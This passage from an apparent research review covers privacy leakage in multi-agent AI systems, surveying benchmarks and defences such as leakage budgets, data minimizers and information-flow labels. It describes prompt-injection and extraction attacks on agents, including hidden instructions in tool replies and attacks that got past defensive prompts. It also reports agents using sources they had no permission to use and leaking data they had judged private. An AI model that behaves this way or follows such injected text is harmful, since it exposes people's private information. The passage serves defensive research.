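Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied the same problem across several agents. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Each agent's data reveals little alone. An attacker who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

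The researchers wrote 119 scenarios, covering both harmful combinations and useful, harmless ones, and tested two main defences. In the Theory-of-Mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to work out, then answers or refuses. In the Collaborative Consensus Defense, the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote on each reply, and a single vote against blocks it. The baseline agents only reasoned step by step before answering.

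| Model | Attacks that failed: baseline | Theory of Mind | Consensus | Harmless requests that succeeded: baseline | Theory of Mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 88.8% | 86.5% | 68.9% | 57.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 96.6% | 89.9% | 65.9% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 94.2% | 88.0% | 63.6% | 61.6% | 66.3% |

Under the baseline, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 68.9% of the time, the same rate as harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, so these agents did not usefully distinguish attacks from harmless requests. Both defences stopped most attacks, and the vote did so without reducing how often harmless requests succeeded.

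However, each agent must see the others' answers to vote on whether the pieces fit together. This copies private fragments to agents that did not have them, which is the internal sharing that data minimization is meant to prevent. A separate monitor could hold the combined history instead, so that only one component sees all of it.

The attack rates are close to a worst case because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the fragments. They wanted to measure whether the agents would release them, not whether an attacker could work out which ones to ask for.

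An agent can also combine facts without an attacker's help. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether an agent reveals a sensitive conclusion that can be drawn only by combining several tool results. In one background check, GPT-5.4 reported that a person's records matched, which was all the task required. Qwen3-32B also completed the task but disclosed that the records pointed to custody and a court outcome. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, agents can identify people from scattered clues and public evidence, sometimes while doing a harmless task.

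It is less clear how often this happens between cooperating agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram confirmed no reconstructed secrets in their search. In their checks on pairs of agents, the judge raised 503 alarms, but manual review confirmed none of them, and in 60 cases one agent already had the value word for word. The two researchers also recorded when each private value first appeared in 20-turn conversations. Of 311 first disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and saved files, 188 came in the first three turns and 69 in the last ten.

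These results are compatible with Patil and colleagues' findings because Ogundoyin and Ikram studied ordinary work, not scenarios designed so that separate pieces of information would reveal a secret when combined. They also checked for a specific protected value, whereas Huang and colleagues' guesser only had to name a common condition or circumstance. On present evidence, secrets pieced together from several agents are mainly a danger when somebody is trying to assemble them, while clues within a single message are a problem in everyday use.

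### Limits on total leakage

If small disclosures add up, a limit on each message is not enough, and the system needs a limit on the total. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* works out how the total can grow when agents pass work down a chain. Each agent i has a secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ. The mutual information I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) measures how much the output reveals about the secret, and is zero if the two are unrelated. If every agent keeps its own leakage below a limit εᵢ, and the secrets are independent, the paper proves this bound on what the final output reveals about all of them:

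I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

If every agent has the same limit ε, the bound is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. The first agent's limit counts 16 times as much as the fifth's, so the paper recommends the strictest control at the start of the chain.

The bound is a ceiling, and it is higher than it needs to be. Suppose each agent's public inputs are independent of the secrets and of earlier messages. Then:

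I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_(N−1) | S_N) ≤ ε_N + I(O_(N−1); S₁, …, S_(N−1))

The first step separates what the output reveals about the last agent's own secret from what it reveals about the earlier ones. The second step holds because the last agent receives information about the earlier secrets only through its incoming message, and processing a message cannot add information about them. Repeating the argument down the chain gives ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N. Five agents that each obey a limit of ε can therefore leak 5ε together, but under these assumptions leakage does not grow exponentially.

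The paper's remedy is to retrain the agents. During training, a penalty for estimated leakage is added to the usual penalty for wrong answers, and developers can weight it differently for each agent. The experiments used chains of two to five small models. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions:

| Agents and training | Estimated leakage | Attacks that failed | Harmless requests that succeeded |
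|---|---|---|---|
| Two, ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| Two, with penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| Five, ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| Five, with penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty cut estimated leakage by almost 90% and lowered performance on harmless work by six points. Leakage under ordinary training roughly doubled when the number of agents rose from two to five, much less than the tenfold rise in the paper's bound. The method requires access to a model's weights, so a clinic that rents its model from another company cannot use it.

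Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, set a budget while the agents run. They measure leakage in bits, where each bit doubles an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. If the chance rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4, the agents have leaked 2 bits. For each outgoing message:

1. A small local model marks the sensitive parts and proposes what to do with each one: keep it, make it less precise, replace it with a template, mask it or delete it.
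2. A fixed program checks the proposal against a rubric, a set of rules that experts wrote for this type of task, and looks up the cost of each choice in bits.
3. The program multiplies the cost by 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a partly trusted recipient or 4 for a hostile one.
4. It adds the cost to a ledger. If the total would exceed the budget, it tries a less revealing version, and if none fits, it blocks the message or asks the user.

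In Xie and Li's flight-booking example, a name counts as 1.2 bits and a date of birth as 1.4. Sending both to the airline uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. Sending them to a partly trusted recipient would use 5.2 bits, so the program would refuse. If an attacker tricks the local model into leaving something unmarked, the program counts any sensitive part it detects itself at the highest rate. This usually makes the system too cautious rather than too open.

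Comparisons on AgentLeak scenarios show how much each part contributes.

| System | Leakage | Task success | Runs over 4 bits, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate, nothing blocked | 6.14 bits | 81.4% | 52.6% |
| Risk estimate with a ledger | 2.34 bits | 70.6% | 7.2% |
| OCELOT with simple rules in place of the local model | 1.63 bits | 73.4% | 0% |
| OCELOT | 0.49 bits | 89.1% | 0% |

A ledger that could only allow or block messages reduced leakage but lowered task success by almost 11 points. Letting it also send a less precise version of a message recovered some of that loss, and the trained model recovered the rest.

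The zeros overstate the guarantee, because simple arithmetic keeps the recorded number of bits within the budget whether or not that number is right. The budget may also be too large for some secrets. Four bits allow a 16-fold increase in the chance of a correct guess, which may be tolerable for a date of birth. But if the secret is whether Helen Marsh is on dialysis, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand, one bit is enough to reveal it. A developer would need a much smaller budget for such secrets, or a rule against sharing the field at all.

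*MNC* also offers a budget that limits how much any one message can raise the estimated risk, given everything sent before it, and limits the total of these increases.

### Who writes the candidates and estimates the risk

*MNC* selects the minimum from a list that people wrote. If a developer lists only the full calendar and the month's free times, the software will send the free times and record them as the minimum necessary. The application also supplies the validator and the risk model. A developer who sees no medical words in the free times might well give them a low risk score.

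Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes would be common. Few people would think of a request for an aisle seat as health information. The risk also depends on what the recipient already knows, since a manager who has seen Helen Marsh leave at noon every Monday needs only a small hint. People also differ in what they mind revealing. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that general privacy norms fail to capture individual users' preferences, so a single risk score will be wrong for some people.

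OCELOT provides the best evidence on how well people can do this work. Experts draft each rubric, test it on at least 100 realistic runs and then try to get private data past it. The approach depends on judging whether a detail is necessary, and annotators in a pilot agreed least about that, with an agreement score of 0.74. After Xie and Li clarified the rule, a second round reached their target of 0.80. A separate group of annotators reached 0.79 on 200 runs with human-written tasks.

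The leakage estimates were less reliable against stronger attackers. Xie and Li aimed for estimates at least as high as the true leakage in 95% of cases. They achieved this in 96.6% of cases against the models they had used to set the estimates and 92.1% against stronger ones, which a safety margin raised to 95.3%. Better models can infer more from the same message, so a developer would have to redo the estimates as attackers improve.

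Rubrics transferred fairly well to new material. When Xie and Li left one type of task out of training and cost-setting, leakage rose from 0.31 to 0.52 bits and task success fell from 91.3% to 86.8%. But experts had written a rubric for the new task. Without a matching rubric, OCELOT can only mask or delete sensitive details, so a task that needs one of them will fail.

Giving an agent too little information can also cause a leak. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that web agents tend to fetch a missing field from sources they have no permission to use.

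Assembling a message from approved fields is easy to automate. In a small test of *MNC* on 50 AgentLeak scenarios, ordinary software produced a usable message every time. When models wrote the approved message in their own words, only 64% of the messages were usable, and the failures were often due to a miscopied value or broken format. The test detected no internal leaks with either method.

Writing the candidates is harder to automate. Routine tasks are the easy case, as they are with permission tables. For an unfamiliar request, a language model could draft the candidates and estimate their risks, but the protection would then depend on how well the model identifies private information.

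## The view that capable models can judge what to share

Someone has to write rubrics, permission tables and message forms before knowing what a particular patient will say. The clinic's appointment message had no field for Helen Marsh's remark that she cannot climb stairs. A capable model could infer that whoever assigns the room needs to know this and that the insurer does not. On this view, developers should rely less on rules and more on a capable model to use discretion, as a sensible receptionist would.

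Contextual integrity partly supports this view, because it holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the setting. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) labelled which of 26 personal details an assistant should reveal in each of eight tasks. The labels for a doctor's appointment and a film recommendation matched on only 8 of the 26. The researchers argue that fixed rules cannot handle this variety, especially in e-mails, texts and images.

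Their own test doesn't show that rules fail, however. For any one privacy preference, the answer key is a table of 26 fields by eight tasks, and a program that looked up the answers in that table would have scored perfectly. The case for judgement depends on tasks the table doesn't cover.

### Instructions and training

The easiest method is to put a privacy instruction in the agent's prompt. In the AgentLeak tests, such an instruction cut leaks in final outputs by more than half but barely changed internal leaks.

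Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, studied why instructions fall short, using 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has to finish a task such as sending an e-mail. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but when it did the task itself, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases, even though its prompt told it to respect privacy. In the cases that leaked, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt instead with finishing the task.

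Training is meant to make the model apply this knowledge without a reminder. In PrivacyAlign, a 2026 project, people marked leaks and missing information in agents' responses and chose which responses they preferred. The project turned these judgments into rewards for reinforcement learning and released a small model with 4 billion parameters.

### Checking before sending

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. One model, the minimizer, reads the user's task and personal data and picks out what the task needs. The other talks to the outside party and has only that selection. With t for the task, U for the user's data and q for the outside party's question:

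U_min = M(t, U)

reply = A(q, t, U_min)

The question q does not appear in the first line, so nothing the outside party says can influence the minimizer M. If the task turns out to need something else, the agent A has to ask the user. This amounts to field-level access control in which a model writes a new permission table for each task.

When a single Gemini Ultra model did everything, it protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45% when the other party invented a pretext for its question, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The user profiles were tidy lists of named fields, though, and a field that reads "mornings only, because of dialysis" would be harder for a minimizer to handle.

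*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues) uses an extractor to list the events in a meeting transcript, a checker to mark each one private or public, and an executor to write the summary. In the main test, the participants discussed a secret about a colleague who joined later, and the summary had to omit the secret and keep the public information.

| Setup | Llama 3.1 70B: leaked secret | Omitted public facts | Either error | GPT-4o: leaked secret | Omitted public facts | Either error |
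|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent, told to work in steps | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents, best version | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

Telling one agent to list the events, classify them and then write the summary stopped nearly all the leaks, but it left out too much, especially with GPT-4o. The results in the three-agent rows are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of eight multi-agent versions, and the best version was different for each model. GPT-4o did best when the checker passed on everything with labels and the executor could not see the transcript. Llama did best when the checker passed on only public facts and the executor could see the transcript.

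Li and colleagues concede that a developer must write the checker's privacy rules by hand for each domain, such as medicine or law, so developers still have to do much of the work that the model's judgement was supposed to save them.

PrivacyChecker, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, needs no second model. It adds a procedure to the agent's own prompt:

1. The agent lists every flow of information that its reply would involve. For each one, it fills in the five parts of a norm in contextual integrity, such as the recipient and the type of information.
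2. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether each flow is appropriate and gives a short reason.
3. It writes the reply, leaving out or generalizing whatever received a "no". A developer can add guidelines at this point, such as a summary of health privacy law.

In the clinic, the scheduling agent would list the type of information (a diagnosis), whom it is about (Helen Marsh), its source (the patient database), its recipient (the insurance agent) and the purpose of sharing it (to check cover). It should then answer "no" when deciding whether to share the diagnosis.

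| Model | Leak rate with a privacy instruction | With PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 to 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 to 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 to 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 to 2.65 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a reduction of over 75% across diverse models with no loss of task performance. Of the eight models they tested, only DeepSeek-R1 had a reduction of more than 75%, and helpfulness fell slightly for all eight.

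Writing the judgements down reduced leaks much more for the weaker model. When the models judged the flows silently, the leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning, but only from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of flows roughly halved its remaining leaks, to 4.3%.

The researchers also read all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model had judged a sensitive flow acceptable. In 11, it had correctly answered "no" and then included the information anyway. A separate program that deleted the rejected items could prevent the second kind of error, but not the misjudgements.

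Privasis, also from 2026, uses a small model trained to rewrite text according to a plain-language privacy instruction. The model might change "Avi cannot attend at 10 because of a medical appointment" to "Avi is unavailable at 10".

### PiSAs: a test with current models

The October 2026 version of PiSAs tests whether current models judge well enough to make rules unnecessary. Its 265 workplace scenarios cover nine kinds of decision, including when to hold a meeting, whether a drone may fly and whether a patient can leave hospital. An average scenario has about 22 facts, held by several people. Each fact is labelled with whether the task needs it and who may know it.

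Gupta and colleagues worked out the smallest set of facts that settles each decision, and kept only scenarios with a single such set. Agents could therefore solve every task without a violation. The facts that a task did not need came in three forms:

- Personal details had nothing to do with the task, such as a colleague's divorce.
- Attached details came with a fact that the task did need, such as the medical reason for an absence.
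- Distractors looked relevant but played no part in the decision, such as a manager's worry about how investors would react to a security incident.

The main comparison ran eight models on 90 of the scenarios, three times each, in three layouts. In one, a single agent served everybody and held all the facts. In the other two, each person had a separate agent, either with a coordinator or peer to peer. All the agents had strict instructions to share the absolute minimum and put privacy above everything else.

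A worked example shows the difference that a layout can make. Maya has to book an architecture review with Eli and Parker, with three possible times and two possible rooms. Eli has a legal consultation at one of the times and cancer treatment at another. Eli also has a hearing disorder that the ventilation in the room called Delta makes much worse. Maya's agent needs only the constraints, but it received more than that:

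| What the task needs | One agent's notes | Reply to the coordinator | Peer-to-peer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli is busy on Monday at 9:00 | Legal consultation | Prior commitment | Prior commitment |
| Eli is busy on Tuesday at 10:00 | Oncology infusion | Medical appointment | Prior commitment |
| Eli cannot use Delta | Named diagnosis and past episodes | Medical condition and past episodes | Medical condition |

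All three layouts produced the correct booking, Wednesday at 10:00 in the other room. The single agent's final schedule mentioned none of Eli's reasons, so a check of the output would have found nothing wrong with how the agent treated Eli.

### How the eight models did

The table gives the share of inappropriate facts that the agents passed on and the share of runs that ended in the correct decision.

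| Model | Inappropriate facts shared: one agent | Coordinator | Peer to peer | Correct decisions: one agent | Coordinator | Peer to peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 57.9% | 47.5% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 19.7% | 78.5% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 24.8% | 65.6% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 22.6% | 17.3% | 65.6% | 45.2% | 51.9% |
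| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 70.4% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 16.1% | 9.2% | 73.7% | 45.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 76.3% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| Average | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

The sharing rates combine leaks from all three runs. In a typical single run, the averages were 29.3%, 17.7% and 12.0%.

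Dividing the facts among several agents reduced inappropriate sharing for every model except Kimi K2.5, which got worse with a coordinator. Much of this improvement probably came from limiting the information each agent had rather than from better judgement. The argument for access control is that an agent serving only Parker cannot share Eli's diagnosis if it does not have it.

The division also made agents withhold facts that the task needed. Single agents gathered 96% of the necessary facts on average, compared with 70% for coordinators and 57% for peer-to-peer agents. Models that shared more of the necessary facts also tended to share more of the inappropriate ones, whereas a model with good judgement would share the necessary facts and hold back the rest. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gathered 83% of the necessary facts with a coordinator and shared 18.1% of the inappropriate ones,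 while Claude Sonnet 5 gathered 55% and shared 12.5%.

That comparison suggests that better models may not solve the problem. The newer Kimi model shared far fewer inappropriate facts than its predecessor, and the larger Qwen model improved on the smaller one in both multi-agent layouts. This pattern does not hold among the most capable models. Fable 5.1 made many more correct decisions than Sonnet 5 but shared no fewer inappropriate facts in any layout. GPT-6 Astra shared less than GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent but slightly more in the peer-to-peer layout.

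With a coordinator, GPT-6 Astra gathered nearly as many of the necessary facts as Fable 5.1 (78% against 83%) but reached the correct decision less than half as often. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why.

Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and layout. A run failed if the agents shared one inappropriate fact, exposed one fact to the wrong person or missed one necessary fact, which is a severe standard when a scenario has 22 facts. The single-agent layout always fails by construction, because everyone shares an agent that holds everyone's secrets. But even the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in the peer-to-peer layout, completed only about one run in five without an error.

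### Private details attached to useful facts

Models rarely shared facts that had nothing to do with the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 0.2% of the unrelated personal details, but 35.7% of the private details attached to necessary facts and 42.9% of the distractors. A test that planted only irrelevant secrets would have found almost no leakage.

To see what would help, Gupta and colleagues changed how the facts appeared in one of the nine tasks, which was to assign software tickets. GPT-5.6 Sol again worked as a single agent.

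| What the agent received with each private fact | Inappropriate facts shared | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| A warning that the details are sensitive | 16.5% | 29.3% |
| A version without the private detail | 4.9% | 42.7% |
| Both | 5.9% | 49.3% |

The warning made almost no difference, which fits the finding that GPT-4o could recognize private information and still leak it. Giving the agent a ready-made safe version, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", worked much better. It also seems to have helped the agent decide correctly, although the margins of error are wide. But someone or something has to write the safe version, which is the same work as declassifying a field or listing candidate messages for MNC.

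The benchmark may be stricter than most people. Three reviewers judged each of 600 facts, and their majority view matched the benchmark's label on appropriateness 86.5% of the time. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority thought a fact was appropriate but the benchmark labeled it inappropriate. Most of these facts were private details attached to useful ones, or weak evidence that might bear on the decision. A reasonable colleague might therefore have made some of the same choices that the benchmark counts as violations by the models.

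### What the scores rest on

The benchmark uses synthetic people and secrets, and no one in its scenarios tries to extract anything. Each run covers a single task, so the benchmark cannot detect when agents misuse a fact they properly learned in an earlier task.

Models also did much of the labelling and scoring. Except where a fixed rule applied, Gemma 3 27B decided who may know each fact by voting as three people with different attitudes to privacy. Human reviewers agreed with 83.5% of a sample of these labels. Two other models judged whether a fact appeared in the agents' text and agreed with people on 88.7% of decisions. Errors of this size could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they could hardly explain failure rates of 80% or more.

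The choice of scenarios matters more. Gupta and colleagues adapted part of AgentSocialBench, another benchmark for agents that serve several people, and ran Claude Sonnet 5 on it with one person's agent acting as the coordinator. A privacy instruction cut inappropriate sharing from 13% to almost nothing on this benchmark, and from 88% to 11% when the same system handled PiSAs's software tickets. The instruction did little to stop facts from reaching the wrong people, which stayed at about 12% on AgentSocialBench and about half on PiSAs. An instruction to share only what the task needs may not help an agent work out who is entitled to know it.

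### What happened when the agents had memory

In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 36 scenarios with and without memory. In the runs with memory, each agent had private notes that only it could read, and all agents could read and write a shared store. The results below are for the peer-to-peer layout. The last two columns give the share of restricted facts that reached at least one person's agent that should not have had them.

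| Privacy instruction | Necessary facts gathered: no memory | Memory | Inappropriate facts in messages: no memory | Memory | Exposed to the wrong users: no memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 92.6% | 31.5% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Mild | 65.0% | 88.7% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 22.0% | 45.9% |
| Strict | 50.1% | 64.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 35.6% |

With a shared memory store, the agents sent about three messages per run instead of 14 because they could look things up in the store, and the exposure shifted from the messages to the store. Monitoring only the messages would therefore give the false impression that memory had improved privacy. In a separate comparison, agents with only private notes exposed 13.4% of restricted facts, the same as agents with no memory, so private notes did not add to the exposure.

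The strict instruction was to write only what every team member was authorized to see, and it included a warning that everybody could see the shared store. The store still ended up with 35.4% of the restricted facts. This is a clear failure of judgement, although the agents had to work out for themselves who was authorized, since only the judges could see the labels.

The result is not evidence against field-level access control, because the store was open to every agent and any restricted fact written there counted as exposed.

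### Whether the checkers added anything

Gupta and colleagues also tried PrivacyChecker and Privasis on GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran PrivacyAlign's model itself as an agent. As a single agent with the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 24.8% of inappropriate facts in the main comparison. Each checker reduced this to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9% with PrivacyChecker and 74.6% with Privasis.

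Those figures are only doubtful evidence that checking works but has a considerable drawback, because the 24.8% comes from the 90 scenarios of the main comparison, while the checkers ran on a smaller sample. The better baseline is probably the memory test's runs of the same model, with the same instruction and no checker, on 36 scenarios. The checkers' results are all consistent with a sample of that size. In the table, "shared" refers to inappropriate facts and "gathered" to necessary ones.

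| Check | One agent: shared | Gathered | Coordinator: shared | Gathered | Peer to peer: shared | Gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 81.4% | 17.6% | 55.4% | 10.3% | 50.1% |
| PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 13.2% | 51.4% | 8.4% | 45.1% |
| Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 41.0% | 10.8% | 26.6% |

Measured this way, PrivacyChecker helped a little with several agents and made almost no difference with one. Privasis mostly removed useful information. The strict instruction had a much larger effect than either checker. With a coordinator and no checker, it reduced inappropriate sharing from 45.6% to 17.6%, but it also cut the necessary facts gathered from 87.5% to 55.4%. PrivacyChecker did much better in its developers' own tests, possibly because it made older models take privacy into account. A recent model under a strict instruction may already do so.

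Better judgement alone would not have stopped the leaks through Privasis, a cleaning model with only 4 billion parameters. In one version of the test, the researchers told it exactly which facts to remove and which to rewrite in each scenario. With a coordinator and no privacy instruction for the agents, 32.6% of the inappropriate facts still got through. A larger model might follow the cleaning instructions more reliably.

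PrivacyAlign's model did worse. As a single agent under the strict instruction, it shared 76.2% of inappropriate facts, about three times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol in the main comparison. With a coordinator, it shared only 1.3%, but it gathered just 2.4% of the necessary facts, so the agents were telling each other almost nothing. It still reached the correct decision in 21.3% of runs, which suggests that some correct decisions in PiSAs are lucky guesses, since most of the tasks have only four or seven possible outcomes.

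This is weak evidence against privacy training in general, because the model is tiny by current standards and Gupta and colleagues do not report how it performed before training. A fair test would be to train a frontier model the same way and compare it with the original on tasks where useful facts appear alongside private details.

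## Do the defences hold when an agent or tool is hostile?

PiSAs measures only accidental leaks, because nobody in its scenarios tries to extract a secret. An attacker makes leaks harder to prevent by controlling some of the text the model reads. A model that would refuse a direct question about Helen Marsh's diagnosis might not recognize the same question when it is written as a form to complete.

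Some researchers think the problem is that models fail to recognise attacks, and that better models and clearer instructions will reduce it. According to an OpenAI figure quoted in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, GPT-5.6 Sol followed hidden instructions one sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. Others, including that paper, argue that a model cannot reliably guard a secret by interpreting a conversation that the attacker is helping to write. They want ordinary code to decide what leaves the system, because persuasion has no effect on it. However, code can compare labels and recipients but cannot detect whether a reworded sentence reveals a diagnosis.

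### What attacks changed in AgentLeak

El Yagoubi and colleagues report that attacks on their benchmark succeeded in 79.9% of runs, with little difference between types of attack.

| Target of the attack | Runs | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | 992 | 79.8% |
| Tools and the content they return | 484 | 78.9% |
| Memory and stored state | 255 | 79.6% |
| Trust between agents | 252 | 82.9% |

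However, an attack counts as successful if any private field leaks through any channel, and most runs leak without an attacker. The message leak rate is about the same with no attacker (69.3%), a weak one (70.6%) and a strong one (66.3%), and chance could explain the differences. The three groups also used different scenarios, which could hide a real effect if the attacked scenarios were already less prone to leaks.

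The agents may have already leaked most of the data without the attacker's help. If a coordinator pastes the whole record into every request, an attacker can do little to increase leakage on a measure that records only whether something leaked. The measure also ignores who receives the data, so a diagnosis that passes from coordinator to worker counts as a successful attack even if the attacker never sees it.

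Attacks made a large difference in *Subjects, Not Authors*, where they raised the share of final answers containing a protected value from 2% to 26%. The AgentLeak results are good evidence of ordinary over-sharing but poor evidence about resistance to attack. The same is true of the 2.4% internal leak rate for the benchmark's interceptor, which combines attacked and unattacked scenarios without separate figures.

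The counts are also inconsistent. El Yagoubi and colleagues assign attacks on instructions and tools to the weak attacker, but those two rows contain 1,476 runs, more than the weak attacker's total of 1,234.

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran a smaller demonstration, with no outside attacker, to test whether models would question a harmful instruction. They built a team of investment agents with deliberate flaws, including a "compliance check" that told agents to verify a client's bank account number with a calculator tool. In a single run per model, four of the five models sent private items to tools, and none put any in the final answer. The researchers write that all five sent private data to tools, but their table shows none for GPT-4o.

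### Instructions that attackers got around

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tests how well careful instructions hold up. Three of the rival defences it examines come from SPR, a framework that alternates between searching for better attacks and better defensive prompts. The second SPR prompt makes the agent follow fixed steps: check who is asking, request consent from the person the data concerns, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. The other two rivals are a privacy prompt from PrivacyLens and the output filter from FAN, a pair of model-based firewalls.

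The researchers then designed three new attacks that use no hidden commands. The first presents the disclosure as shared work. The second reveals the secret through what the agent leaves unchanged, and the third puts the request and the disclosure in separate channels. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times.

| Defence | Latest SPR attack | Shared work | Omission | Separate channels |
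|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR prompt, version 1 | 3.6% | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% |
| SPR prompt, version 2 | 3.0% | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% |
| SPR prompt, version 3 | 1.7% | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% |
| PrivacyLens prompt | 32.5% | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| FAN output filter | 18.6% | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% |

Each new SPR prompt did better against SPR's own attacks, but the second and third did much worse than the first against the new attacks. In a recorded example, the agent decided that the task was internal coordination and that the consent procedure didn't apply. The procedure was sound, but the model had to decide when to start it.

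The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the shared-work attack also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are well behind current models, so a stronger model might have recognized more of these requests. The test of FAN was also incomplete because the researchers turned off its input firewall.

### Labels that follow the data

In information-flow control, software attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks it before a release. This approach does not rely on the model to detect suspicious requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES.

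A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If a message m draws on items x₁ to xₙ, only those who may read every item may read the message:

readers(m) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The software may send m to a group R only if R ⊆ readers(m). This applies MAP-Graph's rule for summaries in memory to anything an agent sends.

A second label records whether data is trusted, and anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Suppose the insurer's reply contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the patient's record somewhere. The reply is labelled untrusted, and so is any action the model proposes after reading it. The software therefore blocks the e-mail even if the model follows the instruction.

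FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were turned off.

### Why labels are hard to keep

When ordinary software copies a phone number, it can copy the number's label too, but a language model writes new text, and any word might depend on anything the model has read. If the scheduling agent turns "type 2 diabetes" into "her blood sugar visit", the new phrase contains no copied text to link it to the protected field.

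Costa and colleagues give each reply the combined label of everything in the model's context. This is safe but soon blocks ordinary work. Once the scheduling agent has read the diagnosis, even the reply "Thursday at 9:20" carries the diagnosis's restrictions, and the messaging agent can't receive it.

FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted data out of the model's context:

1. A tool returns a record with a label on the whole record or on each field.
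2. The software compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field is more restricted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model proposes an action using that name, much as the clinic's messaging agent could address a text to PHONE_1.
4. The software inserts the real value, checks the labels against the policy, and carries out the action or stops.

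When the model needs to know something about a hidden value, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may release a yes-or-no answer because it contains at most one bit. This limits the damage from a hidden instruction but, as with OCELOT's budget, does not protect a yes-or-no secret.

Another method, from Siddiqui and colleagues, finds the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label, but its accuracy depends on finding the right messages.

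FIDES guarantees only that protected data does not flow directly to the wrong place. Someone who can see the agent's actions may still infer something about the data. If the scheduling agent contacts the dialysis unit after reading a record, the contact itself reveals something about the record, whatever the message contains. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

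FIDES also takes its labels from the tools. Its threat model covers false or malicious data that honest tools fetch, but a compromised tool could label a medical record as public, and the software would then follow that label and release the record.

### How FlowSeal decides what may leave

FlowSeal, the interceptor from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), applies labels to requests from deceptive outsiders. For example, an outside agent might invite the clinic's scheduling agent to help edit a document about Helen Marsh.

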